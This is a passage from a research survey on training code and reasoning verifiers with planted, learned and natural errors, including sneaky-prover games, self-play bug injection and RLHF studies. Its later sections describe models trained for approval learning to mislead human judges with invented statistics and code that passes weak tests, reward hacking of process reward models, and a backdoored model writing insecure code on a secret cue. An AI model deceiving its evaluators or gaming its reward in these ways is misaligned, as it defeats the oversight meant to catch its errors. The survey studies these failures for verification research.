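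To test on natural errors, Allamanis and colleagues searched the histories of 285,000 Python packages and kept 2,374 real bugs that an edit in their chosen set could have produced. They also trained detectors on bugs made by edits picked at random from the same set.

| Detector | Training bugs | Accuracy on random bugs | Real bugs found and repaired | Real code recognized as correct after the fix |
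|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network | Random | 69.4% | 21.2% | 47.5% |
| Graph network | Learned | 69.6% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| Transformer | Random | 63.9% | 20.6% | 52.5% |
| Transformer | Learned | 64.0% | 24.0% | 28.6% |

This comparison isolates the effect of learning where to put the flaw, which the mathematics experiments did not. Training on learned bugs made almost no difference to the detectors' scores on random bugs but added 3.0 and 3.4 points on real ones. It also led to more false alarms on correct code. When Allamanis and colleagues varied the confidence threshold for raising a warning, the detectors trained on learned bugs still had the better overall balance of bugs found to false alarms.

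The selector's bugs were no more realistic than the random ones, at least in type. Swapped arguments made up 11.9% of the real bugs, 8.4% of the random ones and 23.8% of the selector's. To match the real mix of types, about 19% of the random bugs would have to change type, compared with about 24% of the selector's. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector produces bugs that are "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". They suspect it helps by avoiding easy bugs, which forces the detector to learn deeper patterns. The selector may also have put its bugs in more realistic places, which comparing types would not show.

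BugLab did not run tests on its bugs, and some of them did not change what the code did. Python's *find* function returns −1 when it can't find a piece of text and never returns anything lower, so replacing "== −1" with "<= −1" has no effect. No detector can learn to spot such a "bug" by reasoning about what the code does, so a selector trained to raise the detector's loss may come to favour it. The team examined 1,000 warnings from its best detector on popular packages, and only 19 pointed to real bugs.

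### Why detectors fail on real code

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) separated two causes of such failures. The ETH Zurich team trained a detector on randomly inserted variable mistakes, and it was almost perfect on new code with bugs of the same kind. When they replaced the inserted bugs in the test with real ones from GitHub, precision (the share of warnings that were right) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) fell by 56%. They then added a large amount of correct code, because correct programs outnumber buggy ones by roughly 2,000 to 1 in practice, and precision dropped to 3%.

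To address this, they trained in two stages, first on about 150,000 inserted bugs and then on several hundred real bugs among many more correct functions. The results for wrong-operator bugs show what each stage contributes.

| First stage | Second stage | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs | None | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| None | Real bugs | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Random bugs | Random bugs, as rare as the real ones | 26.9% | 5.9% |
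| Random bugs | Real bugs | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second stage used planted or natural errors. Using natural errors raised recall more than sevenfold and nearly doubled precision. But 872 real bugs were not enough on their own. A detector for misused variables trained only on real bugs classified every function as correct.

He and colleagues also tried BugLab's learned bugs in the first stage, with a graph network as the detector. After the same second stage on real bugs, this network found 158 of 491 real operator bugs with 51.8% precision, while a network that had started on random bugs found 58 with 44.6% precision. For misused variables, the two networks found only two and four of 336 bugs, too few to compare. Learned flaws can therefore prepare a detector for natural errors much better than random ones, but the evidence comes from one type of bug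 and from networks far smaller than today's language models.

### People in the sneaky prover's place

For CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, McAleese and colleagues paid programmers to add subtle bugs to ChatGPT's Python answers and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The programmers also checked that a current critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not enforce this rule strictly but found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The team also replaced the critic twice with a newer one, so the programmers had to adapt, much as a sneaky prover does between rounds.

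The team then trained the critic by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its critiques, which were mostly of code with planted bugs. To test it on natural errors, the team used answers in which a rater had already pointed out a clear problem. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural ones. The preference was weaker on natural bugs partly because people had already caught each of those bugs once and wrote more complete critiques of them.

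There is better evidence that the planted bugs skewed the critic. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, and McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Yet GPT-4 rated critics trained only on unaltered answers much worse on both kinds of bug. The team suspects that raters agreed less often about a critique when they had no known bug to check it against. If so, planted bugs helped mainly by giving raters a known answer, which did not require the bugs to be realistic.

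People can catch the natural bugs in the main test. In another experiment, the team sampled many solutions to programming-competition problems and asked people to choose between one that passed the tests and one that failed. An early critic did not significantly help them choose correctly, so its success on planted bugs did not extend to natural errors this hard.

McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs instead, which they thought would plausibly make the bugs more like the assistant's usual mistakes. BugLab's mix of bug types gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI has since moved towards reviewing code in daily use. Trębacz (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reports that a model reviews all of the company's internal code changes, that over 80% of developers' reactions are positive, and that this work exposed complications that fixed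 benchmarks had missed.

### Bugs made by accident

In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, to produce both planted and natural bugs. The model worked as an agent that could edit files and run commands. In one condition they told it to insert a subtle bug. In the other they told it to add a feature without breaking anything, and kept the result if an existing test failed. These accidental bugs are natural errors, except that when no test failed, the team had the agent keep changing the code until one did.

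The accidental bugs were spread more evenly across types, and their mix was closer to that in real repositories. The deliberate ones clustered around faulty bookkeeping and data that two parts of a program share by mistake. But the prompt for deliberate bugs had suggested these kinds, including "shared reference issues with mutable objects", so a different prompt might have made the difference smaller.

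The deliberate bugs were closer in size to real ones. They touched 1.3 files on average, compared with 1.2 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Accidental bugs touched 4.2 files and added over 400 lines, because each came with a new feature. This may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 repaired only 41.4% of them, compared with 54.6% of the deliberate ones. GPT-4o did better on the accidental bugs, repairing 18.5% of them and 13.4% of the deliberate ones.

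To compare the bugs as training material, Sonwane and colleagues took a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified and trained it further on 1,200 successful repairs. Repairs of deliberate bugs left its score unchanged, while repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9%, or about 10 more issues out of 500. The same kind of training on accidental bugs did not improve a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also note that accidental bugs may become scarce if stronger models stop breaking things when they add features.

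### One model that breaks and repairs

In several recent systems, the inserted bugs train a model to repair code rather than judge it. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) used one 32-billion-parameter model as both bug injector and solver. As injector, the model explores a repository, adds a bug, and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect it. Automatic checks then confirm that the original tests passed before the change and fail after it, and that every altered file contributes to the failure. As solver, the model receives the tests it must satisfy and tries to repair the code.

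If *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed, the injector's reward is:

- −1, if the bug fails the checks;
- −0.8, if *s* is 0 or 1;
- 1 − 1.8*s*, otherwise.

The injector receives a reward of 0.55 for a bug that the solver repairs a quarter of the time, 0.1 for one it repairs half the time, and −0.8 for one it never repairs. A sneaky prover, by contrast, would receive its highest reward for a flaw that always fooled the verifier. The solver's failed repairs also become new bugs for it to work on, and these contain on-policy errors because the model made them while trying to fix the code.

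The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a version trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests from people. Training only on repairs of bugs from earlier runs worked less well than training with a fresh supply of bugs. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing this with reversals of past changes from the repository's history worked best.

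Rewarding the injector for bugs the solver found hard made almost no difference, since an injector rewarded only for passing the checks produced nearly the same improvement. Wei and colleagues suspect that the solver's success rate over a few attempts is too noisy to learn from. The injector also shared its weights with the solver, so its bugs kept changing even without that feedback. Still, this is the most direct test in software of whether to reward a capable model for bugs its opponent finds hard.

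Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-growth*, found another weakness in the signal. In their trial, a model tried four times to repair each of 63 injected bugs. It failed every time on 47 and succeeded every time on three, so 79% of the bugs gave it no contrast between good and bad attempts. They added a stronger teacher model that supplies working repairs, and rewarded the injector for bugs that the student could learn from. On SWE-Bench Pro, this raised a model's score from 27.7% to 31.7%, while their version of Wei and colleagues' self-play method reached 29.1%. Training on the teacher's repairs of planted bugs, with no self-play, reached 30.8%. Scores vary by about a point between runs, but these results give little reason to prefer self-play alone to training on planted bugs with working repairs.

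### Drift away from real bugs

An injector that can edit freely may also come to produce bugs that no person would write. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, tested this with bugs from four sources, all in the same 127 programming tasks. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a seven-billion-parameter model, to break and repair short programs. The injector earned full reward for bugs that the model repaired in one to three out of four attempts.

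| Training | Bugs planted by people | Model errors edited by people | Errors by the starting model | Errors by gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| Untrained injector, plus reference bugs | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% |
| Self-play | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% |

*Each figure is the share of bugs repaired in one attempt.*

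People made the bugs in the first source by editing correct programs, so these are planted flaws, although Choi and colleagues call them realistic. The last two sources are natural errors, and on these self-play did no better than an untrained injector. The untrained injector had some help, because its repairer also trained on reference bugs from all four sources. Repair rates under self-play rose early in training and then fell, especially on bugs that people wrote or edited. The table doesn't show this decline, presumably because the team used separate tasks to choose which version of each model to report. Giving the injector and the repairer separate weights did not stop the decline.

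Anchored self-play makes two changes, both using 900 reference bugs from the four sources. The injector gets a bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits, as measured by a model that turns code into lists of numbers, and the repairer trains on some of the reference bugs. Plain self-play had an average repair rate of 29.1%. With either change alone, the rate was at most 30.9%, and with both it was 36.1%. Even 50 reference bugs helped. When all the references were bugs planted by people, the model repaired only 11–12% of the natural errors, about half as many as with the full mixture. A few real examples can therefore make the learned flaws more useful, but they have to be the kind of error the model needs to repair.

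Models can also learn from real bugs without adversarial training. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to programming problems so that it can insert similar mistakes into correct programs. The two answers in each pair had to be at least 70% alike, so the model learns mistakes that a small edit can fix rather than ones that require a new approach.

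### From code to written reasoning

The software evidence supports ranking natural errors first, provided there are enough of them. The strongest evidence is the second training stage in He and colleagues' work. Whether learned flaws rank above planted ones depends on how the planted flaws are made. Learned bugs beat random ones in BugLab, but a capable model with good instructions gained almost nothing from a reward for difficulty. The software evidence also doesn't show that learned flaws resemble natural errors more closely. In BugLab, learned bugs helped even though their mix of types matched that of real bugs slightly less well than the random bugs' mix did.

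Some of this evidence may not apply to reasoning in prose. Precision fell to 3% largely because bugs are rare in finished code, whereas mistakes are common in answers to hard problems. The fall in recall is more relevant, because it appeared as soon as real bugs replaced inserted ones. BugLab's selector was also limited to a menu of code edits, such as changing an operator. It could not add a reassuring sentence, as a model writing prose could, so it had little chance to exploit a verifier's bias toward certain wording.

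The bigger difference between software and mathematics is that software has tests. Tests show that a bug breaks something and check the repair, so a model can learn to fix code without a trained verifier. In mathematics, an answer key provides only some of these checks, and many arguments have no answer key.

A planted bug also sits inside a program that is otherwise correct. Without seeing the test results, GPT-5.2 repaired 67.7% of the bugs that people had planted in Choi and colleagues' tasks, but only 17–20% of the models' own errors in the same tasks. Undoing a small edit is easier than fixing a program based on a misunderstanding of the task. Natural errors in written reasoning can also come from misunderstanding the task, and a sneaky prover that only alters one step of a correct solution will rarely produce errors of that kind.

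## Comparing planted, learned and natural errors in reasoning

Written reasoning has no equivalent of the bug history in a code repository, so researchers who plant errors in reasoning have to decide for themselves what makes an error realistic. They have chosen different tests, and errors that pass one can fail another.

### Four kinds of closeness

| Closeness in | What has to hold | How to test it |
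|---|---|---|
| Kind | Both sources contain the same types of error | Sort the errors into types |
| Context | Each type occurs about as often, and in similar places | Compare frequencies on the same problems |
| Appearance | A classifier can't tell which source an error came from | Train a classifier on both sources |
| Transfer | A verifier trained on one source also catches errors from the other | Train on one source and test on the other |

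Planted errors can differ greatly from natural ones. For example, a model might tend to forget the carry when it adds, while a rule plants errors by changing the last digit of a sum.

| Sum | Correct answer | Planted flaw | Natural error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 + 38 | 85 | 86 | 75 |
| 26 + 57 | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| 64 + 19 | 83 | 88 | 73 |

All six wrong answers are slips in addition, and the planted and natural errors occur in the same three sums, so they match in kind and, at this level of detail, in context. But a verifier trained on the correct answers and the planted flaws could learn to check only the last digit, which would catch every planted flaw but miss every natural error. For example, it would reject 86 because 7 + 8 ends in 5.

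Appearance has a closer link to transfer. Any verifier can double as a classifier if one labels everything it rejects as planted and everything it accepts as natural. On an equal mixture of the two sources, the accuracy of this classifier is

½ + ½ × (share of planted flaws caught − share of natural errors caught)

In the example, that is 100%. If even the best possible classifier were right only 55% of the time, no verifier's catch rate for planted flaws could exceed its rate for natural errors by more than 10 percentage points. But nobody has the best possible classifier, and an ordinary one's failure is weaker evidence that the gap is small. A successful classifier doesn't rule out transfer either. If every planted solution opened with "Therefore", a classifier could separate the sources perfectly, yet a verifier that redid each sum would catch the errors in both.

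Transfer to natural errors matters most here, because those are the errors the verifier is meant to catch. Transfer also depends on who made the errors. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) finds a substantial gap between how well language models judge students' mathematics and how well they judge machine-written solutions.

### Planted errors that match a model's own

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, David Wu, Shreyas Kapur and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, took unusual care to try to match natural errors. They wanted to teach small models to notice and fix their own mistakes without reinforcement learning. They used Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

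For multiplication, the team trained models on correct working and looked at the mistakes the models still made. They then wrote rules to imitate those mistakes. One rule adds or drops a carry in a column that sums to 9 or 10, so that 9,872 + 86,380 becomes 106,252 instead of 96,252. Others change one or two digits, or shift the result by a small amount. The team tuned the mix of rules on a separate model.

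In the main training, 80% of the solutions were correct and the rest contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The models learned to write the admission and the correction, but the training did not reward them for writing the error.

To check the match, Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication solutions in which a model trained only on correct working had made a mistake. They stopped each solution just before the first wrong step and used their rules to generate 10,000 wrong versions of that step. These versions included the model's exact mistake 95.3% of the time for Qwen2.5, 96.0% for Llama 3.2 and 99.0% for Gemma 3.

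This test is generous, because an error that the rules produce only once in 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of counting as covered. But the team also measured how often the rules produced each error. For about 70% of Qwen2.5's mistakes and 30% of Gemma 3's, the rules had a more than 15% chance of producing the exact wrong step. The planted errors were therefore of the same kinds as the models' own mistakes, and many occurred at similar rates.

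The models still recognized natural errors much less often than planted ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 reported a mistake after 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. By the formula above, these reports alone would be enough to tell whether an error was planted or natural about 81% of the time, even though the rules could reproduce 99% of the natural errors. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones.

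The Sudoku result is more dramatic but provides less evidence about matched errors, because the team measured coverage only in multiplication. They also counted a Sudoku move as an error if the numbers already on the board did not force it, so even a correct number counted as a natural error if the model placed it too early.

Qwen2.5 did better in multiplication, where it recognized 78% of natural errors and 100% of planted ones. But the share it corrected fell from 99% for planted errors to 40% for natural ones, and in a quarter of its failures it either flagged a mistake or carried on, then repeated the same wrong result. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy in multiplication by less than five points for every model. In Sudoku, it added roughly 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and nothing for Gemma 3.

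A likely reason is that natural errors occur where the model's own arithmetic is unreliable. If a rule plants the same wrong digit in a sum the model usually gets right, the model will notice it. But when the model gets a sum wrong by itself, it has to check the sum with the same unreliable arithmetic. Wu and colleagues similarly blame errors that depend on context, though they leave the mechanism open.

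If this explanation is right, the result may not carry over fully to a separate verifier, which could have different weaknesses from the model it judges. The experiment tested self-correction after supervised training. It did not train a second model to judge solutions, and the planted errors did not adapt to feedback.

The team also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. In early trials, the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or made implausible mistakes. Kim and Lee's sneaky translator did the same before training.

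### Failures that look realistic

In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models to identify which agent caused a failure, and how, in systems where several language-model agents share a task. They took successful runs and had a prompted model interfere with one or more agents, either by altering what an agent read or by replacing what it wrote. They kept the runs that then failed, which gave them 9,533 failed runs with known causes.

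The errors followed 14 types that other researchers had identified in more than 150 real failures, so by design they were the same kinds of error. The team made between 1,513 and 2,310 examples of each type, a fairly even spread, so there is no reason to expect the frequencies to match those of real failures. Human experts who classified 100 of the runs agreed with the intended labels almost as well as they agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the labels are correct, but it doesn't show that the errors are realistic.

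To test how realistic their artificial runs were, Kong and colleagues used a small language model to turn each run into an embedding, a list of numbers that places runs with similar content close together. They compared the artificial runs with two collections of real failures. The average positions of the two real collections were 0.490 apart, while the artificial runs were 0.521 from one and 0.398 from the other. The artificial runs were therefore about as close to real failures as the two real collections were to each other. The artificial and real runs also scored 0.11 on a measure of how cleanly they separate, where 1 is perfect separation and values near 0 mean the groups overlap.

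These figures show that the runs are broadly alike in content. They provide little information about the errors, because most of the text in a failed run describes the task and the agents' ordinary work. Embedding the original successful runs would have shown how much the errors contributed to the similarity. If those runs were equally close to the real failures, the test would not be measuring how realistic the errors are. Groups with nearby averages can also differ in a detail that a trained classifier would detect.

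The same study includes a more useful test, which measures transfer. The team trained models on the artificial failures and tested them on Who&When, a set of 184 real, human-annotated failures. The table gives the F1 scores for naming the faulty agents. F1 combines the share of named agents that were at fault with the share of faulty agents that the model named.

| Model | Artificial failures, before and after training | Real failures, before and after training |
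|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.6 → 60.0 | 40.9 → 43.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.3 → 64.8 | 27.8 → 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |

*Supervised training only, with Qwen3-8B in its non-reasoning mode.*

All three models gained at least 32 points on artificial failures, but two of them gained less than three on real ones. Even the gains on real failures may be slightly overstated, because the team used the same failures to help decide to stop training after two passes through the data. Scores on them peaked at that point and then fell, which the team attributes to the models learning the style of the artificial runs.

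Reinforcement learning on the same artificial failures gave smaller gains on artificial failures and larger gains on real ones, where the three scores rose to 50.8, 50.9 and 54.4. Transfer therefore depends on both the training method and the errors in the training data, and Wu and colleagues might have found a smaller drop with a different method.

Another way to make wrong steps look natural is to take them from correct solutions. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) warns that planted errors can contain superficial traces that a verifier learns to exploit. Its method takes a later step from a correct solution and presents it as the next one. The step may be true and its wording is natural, but the steps before it don't support it. Such steps might not look planted when read alone, but they all skip ahead, a fault that may be rare among a model's real mistakes.

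### Transfer without a close match

A verifier can learn something from errors unlike those it is tested on. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Yinghui Chi and Yuanhong Wang of Jilin University planted errors in symbolic logic and tested the resulting verifier on mathematics. They started from a chain of deductions that a theorem prover had confirmed. At one step they inserted an error suited to the rule used there, such as reversing the rule's direction, and recalculated everything after it as if the false step were true. For most error types, the prover also confirmed that the false step did not follow from the steps before it. A model then rewrote the correct and flawed chains in ordinary English, with the same names and background in both.

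This produces solutions with a single known fault followed by consistent reasoning. Some strong models had trouble finding the fault. On 100 of these solutions, GPT-5 identified the first wrong step 57.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 82.5%. The later sneaky solutions in OpenAI's experiment also tended to have one fault followed by consistent reasoning, according to GPT-4's ratings.

Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and tested it on ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' collection of natural errors in mathematics. The average F1 score rose from 4.1 without this training to 10.0 after 5,000 examples and 19.2 after 20,000. The training transferred even though its logic problems were not closely matched to the mathematics problems in the test.

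But 19.2 is still low, and the starting score of 4.1 suggests that the untrained model could barely do the task. Some of the gain may come from learning what a judgement of each step should look like. On the olympiad problems, the score fell from 5.3 to 4.1 before rising to 18.6. The verifier was more useful for choosing the best of eight solutions to logic problems, where it raised Llama's average score from 0.528 to 0.591, compared with 0.575 for the best alternative verifier.

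Adding harder cases can fill some of the gaps that planted errors leave. *SAFE* (2026) describes a verifier for questions that require combining several facts. The researchers analysed the verifier's weaknesses, then chose harder cases to add to the planted errors. Training on both improved results by an average of 2.9 points over training on planted errors alone. The comparison does not show how much of this gain came from the choice of cases and how much came from having more data.

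*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) measured how well a verifier detects errors from sources increasingly unlike those in its training. The verifier rejected 91% of faulty programs made by familiar rules, 84% of those made by new rules, 79% of variants from a generator not used in training, and 74% of incorrect repairs that independent systems had produced while trying to write correct ones. Reinforcement learning outperformed supervised training by 11 to 12 points in all four cases. The 17-point drop is far smaller than the 63 points that Gemma 3 lost in multiplication, but the tasks and models differ too much to identify the cause.

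### What is known about learned flaws

No published study appears to have trained separate verifiers on planted, learned and natural errors in reasoning, then tested all three verifiers on the same natural errors. Experiments on learned errors each cover part of this comparison. Self-Play Critic improved at detecting natural errors, but had no control trained for as long on other errors. BugLab had such a control, but only for code.

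In mathematics, the nearest thing to a control is a row labelled "Hard Neg." in the results of Juneja and colleagues. A hard negative in machine learning is a wrong example that is easy to mistake for a right one, so the row probably describes a verifier trained on a fixed set of such steps. Juneja and colleagues do not define the label or explain whether the steps were natural errors or planted flaws, how many there were, or who chose them.

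| Verifier guiding the solver | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against a sneaky prover | 83.3% | 81.8% |
| ReST-MCTS | 80.7% | 79.9% |
| "Hard Neg." | 80.0% | 76.2% |
| ARM | 76.1% | 59.9% |

*Each figure is the plain average of the solver's published scores on five mathematics tests.*

The verifier trained against a sneaky prover beat "Hard Neg." by 3.3 points with GPT-OSS-120B as the solver and by 5.6 with the other solver. The printed averages are faulty and would make the second lead 9.0 points. With GPT-OSS-120B, most of the lead came from OlympiadBench, where it was 10.2 points. It averaged about 1.6 points on the other four tests.

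These figures are better for learned flaws, but the difference can't be attributed to learning when the alternative is undefined. The test is also indirect, because a solver's accuracy depends on both the verifier's false alarms and the natural errors it catches.

The ARM row shows that training a model to produce difficult errors does not guarantee a better verifier. ARM also trains a generator by reinforcement learning, and it uses disagreement between two verifiers to pick out likely mistakes. Juneja and colleagues' version did worse than "Hard Neg." with both solvers. It may have done worse because two verifiers can disagree about a correct step, so some of ARM's supposed errors may not be errors. Juneja and colleagues also had to adapt the method, which its inventors designed for judging whole answers.

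A test of appearance like the one in *AEGIS* would be especially hard to interpret for these learned flaws. Juneja and colleagues' oracle includes a similarity filter that uses the same embedding model Kong and colleagues used, so the sneaky prover's errors would look close to ordinary reasoning partly because the reward required it.

Researchers could compare natural, planted and learned errors directly by training a separate copy of the same base verifier on each kind. Each copy would see the same number of errors, on the same problems, along with the same correct solutions. They could then test the copies on mistakes by models that supplied no training data, setting the thresholds so that each copy raised the same number of false alarms. Sorting the errors by type and by where they occur would also show whether verifiers transfer better to errors that are similar in kind or in context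 to those they trained on. Existing experiments have taken most of these steps, but separately.

### Natural errors from models trained for approval

The distinction between learned flaws and natural errors becomes less clear when ordinary training rewards a model for being convincing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards responses that people approve of, usually through a second model that predicts their approval. Nobody asks the model to make mistakes, but it gets as much reward for a mistake that people accept as for a correct answer.

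Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's judgement. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They rewarded the question-answering model using either a model trained on judgements of such arguments or a model of general preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each program, a stand-in for the simple tests that people tend to write.

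The team then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with 10 minutes for each. Approval rose after training, but correctness barely changed. To see whether the mistakes had become more convincing, the researchers looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
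|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training changed the errors in ways one would expect from a sneaky prover. Before training, arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and used invented statistics or selective quotations. Faulty programs became harder to read but often passed every test the judges wrote.

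However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the story task. The training cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could score an argument only on how it sounded. When they repeated the training with a general reward model, full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the signs of reward hacking disappeared.

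Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the training had truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and that a tight length limit may have encouraged dense code. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. Their findings make the original experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but it remains a useful example of what happens when a reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model trained on such a reward has much the same incentive as a sneaky prover, except that it earns no bonus for being wrong.

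Juneja and colleagues derive a formula for the effect of the drift penalty that makes this comparison exact in an idealized case. Suppose a starting model writes wrong answer A nine times as often as wrong answer B, and the verifier scores them 0.2 and 0.8. With *β* at 0.2, training for the verifier's score multiplies the frequency of B relative to A by exp(0.6/0.2), or about 20, so B then appears more than twice as often as A. A sneaky prover rewarded with the verifier's score for wrong answers and nothing for correct ones ends up with the same ratio, so the two models have the same distribution of mistakes even though they differ in how often they are right.

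A model rewarded only for correct answers gets no reward for either A or B, so A stays nine times as common. This fits a control experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on true correctness misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. In practice, a sneaky prover also has a different prompt and trains against a changing verifier, so its flaws would match an approval-trained model's errors less exactly. But the calculation suggests that learned flaws should be most realistic when the model under test was trained for approval by a similar verifier. That is less likely in mathematics, where many developers reward models for a correct final answer.

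Wen and colleagues also found a difference between deliberate and unintended flaws. Other researchers' detector, which used a model's internal activity, had almost perfectly identified insecure code from a model trained to write it on a secret cue. A similar detector did little better than guessing on the programs from Wen and colleagues' model. The first detector may have picked up a state that goes with deliberate sabotage, which a model making honest mistakes would lack. A verifier that sees only the finished solution can't use that signal, but one with access to a sneaky prover's internal activity might learn to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the error.

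Later studies show that natural errors can become harder to catch as models improve or train against a verifier. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In another, researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions. This removed 43% of the gain in reward, which means that much of what the model had learned was a style of writing that the verifier scored too highly.

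## Collapse caused by the contest between the two models

Training against a sneaky prover does not always improve the verifier, even when an answer key labels every solution correctly. In a collapse, further training stops improving the verifier's ability to tell right from wrong, or makes it worse. Most of the evidence about the causes comes from side experiments in papers whose main run succeeded, so the evidence for a given failure is often a single run.

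### Recognizing the author instead of the error

After the first round, a verifier trains on solutions from both provers. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong. If the two provers write in noticeably different ways, the verifier can score well by learning to identify which prover wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics.

Suppose 95% of helpful solutions are correct, 95% of sneaky ones are wrong, and every sneaky solution but no helpful one opens with "Let us". A verifier that rejects solutions with that opening and accepts the rest will be right 95% of the time, but it will accept every natural error the helpful prover makes. An ordinary test on new solutions from the same two provers won't reveal this, because the verifier will be right 95% of the time on those too.

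Kirchner and colleagues looked for this problem in their grade-school mathematics experiment. They trained a very small model, called a discriminator, to guess which of the two provers had written a solution, and trained a new one for every 400 steps of the provers' training. They scored it by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC AUC), which is the chance that the discriminator ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last.

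The game can remove such a clue by itself. Once the verifier has learned to mark down the sneaky style, the sneaky prover has to write more like the helpful one to earn a high score. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that solutions written after the provers have separated do not make the verifier more robust. They did not test this by training one verifier with those solutions and another without them. The discriminator was also small enough that it could have missed subtler differences.

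Games in which the provers alter one step of a correct solution avoid much of the collapse. The choice of reward matters more when the provers write whole solutions.

### A reward that puts being wrong first

Kirchner and colleagues also tried another reward, Correctness-Gated Convincingness, and the styles did not converge under it. A solution that fits the prover's role earns the verifier's score, and any other solution earns −2. Practically all scores are higher than −2, so the sneaky prover earns more for practically any wrong solution than for a correct one, as the theory requires. The reward in the main experiment, Signed Relative Convincingness, breaks that rule because it gives −1 to every solution, correct or wrong, that scores no better than its batch's average.

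An invented batch of four solutions from the sneaky prover shows the difference.

| Solution | Verifier's score | Correctness-Gated reward | Signed Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Correct | 1.0 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Wrong, with an obvious mistake in an odd style | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong, with a subtle mistake in a normal style | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | −1.1 | −0.5 |

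Roughly, reinforcement learning makes a solution more likely if its reward is above average. The subtle mistake's reward is above average under both schemes. The obvious mistake's reward is barely above average under the Correctness-Gated reward and is the lowest of the four solutions under the Signed Relative reward.

The gap is wider early in training, when subtle mistakes are rare. In a batch with three correct solutions that score 1 and one obvious mistake that scores −1, the Correctness-Gated reward gives the obvious mistake one point more than the correct solutions, while the Signed Relative reward gives it half a point less. Under the Correctness-Gated reward, the sneaky prover can therefore learn to make whatever mistakes it finds first, and only then learn to make them convincing. By then, its writing may be quite unlike the helpful prover's.

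The training curves fit this account. Under the Correctness-Gated reward, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its convincingness rose more slowly than under the Signed Relative reward. The provers also remained easy to tell apart. If the verifier had been growing more robust, the sneaky prover should have needed more steps to succeed each round than in the one before, but the number fell between rounds 1 and 3 and rose only from round 5.

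Given that late rise, the verifier may just have needed more rounds. Kirchner and colleagues also reused a mixture of old and new solutions that they had tuned for the Signed Relative reward, which may have disadvantaged the other reward.

### Rewarding only convincingness

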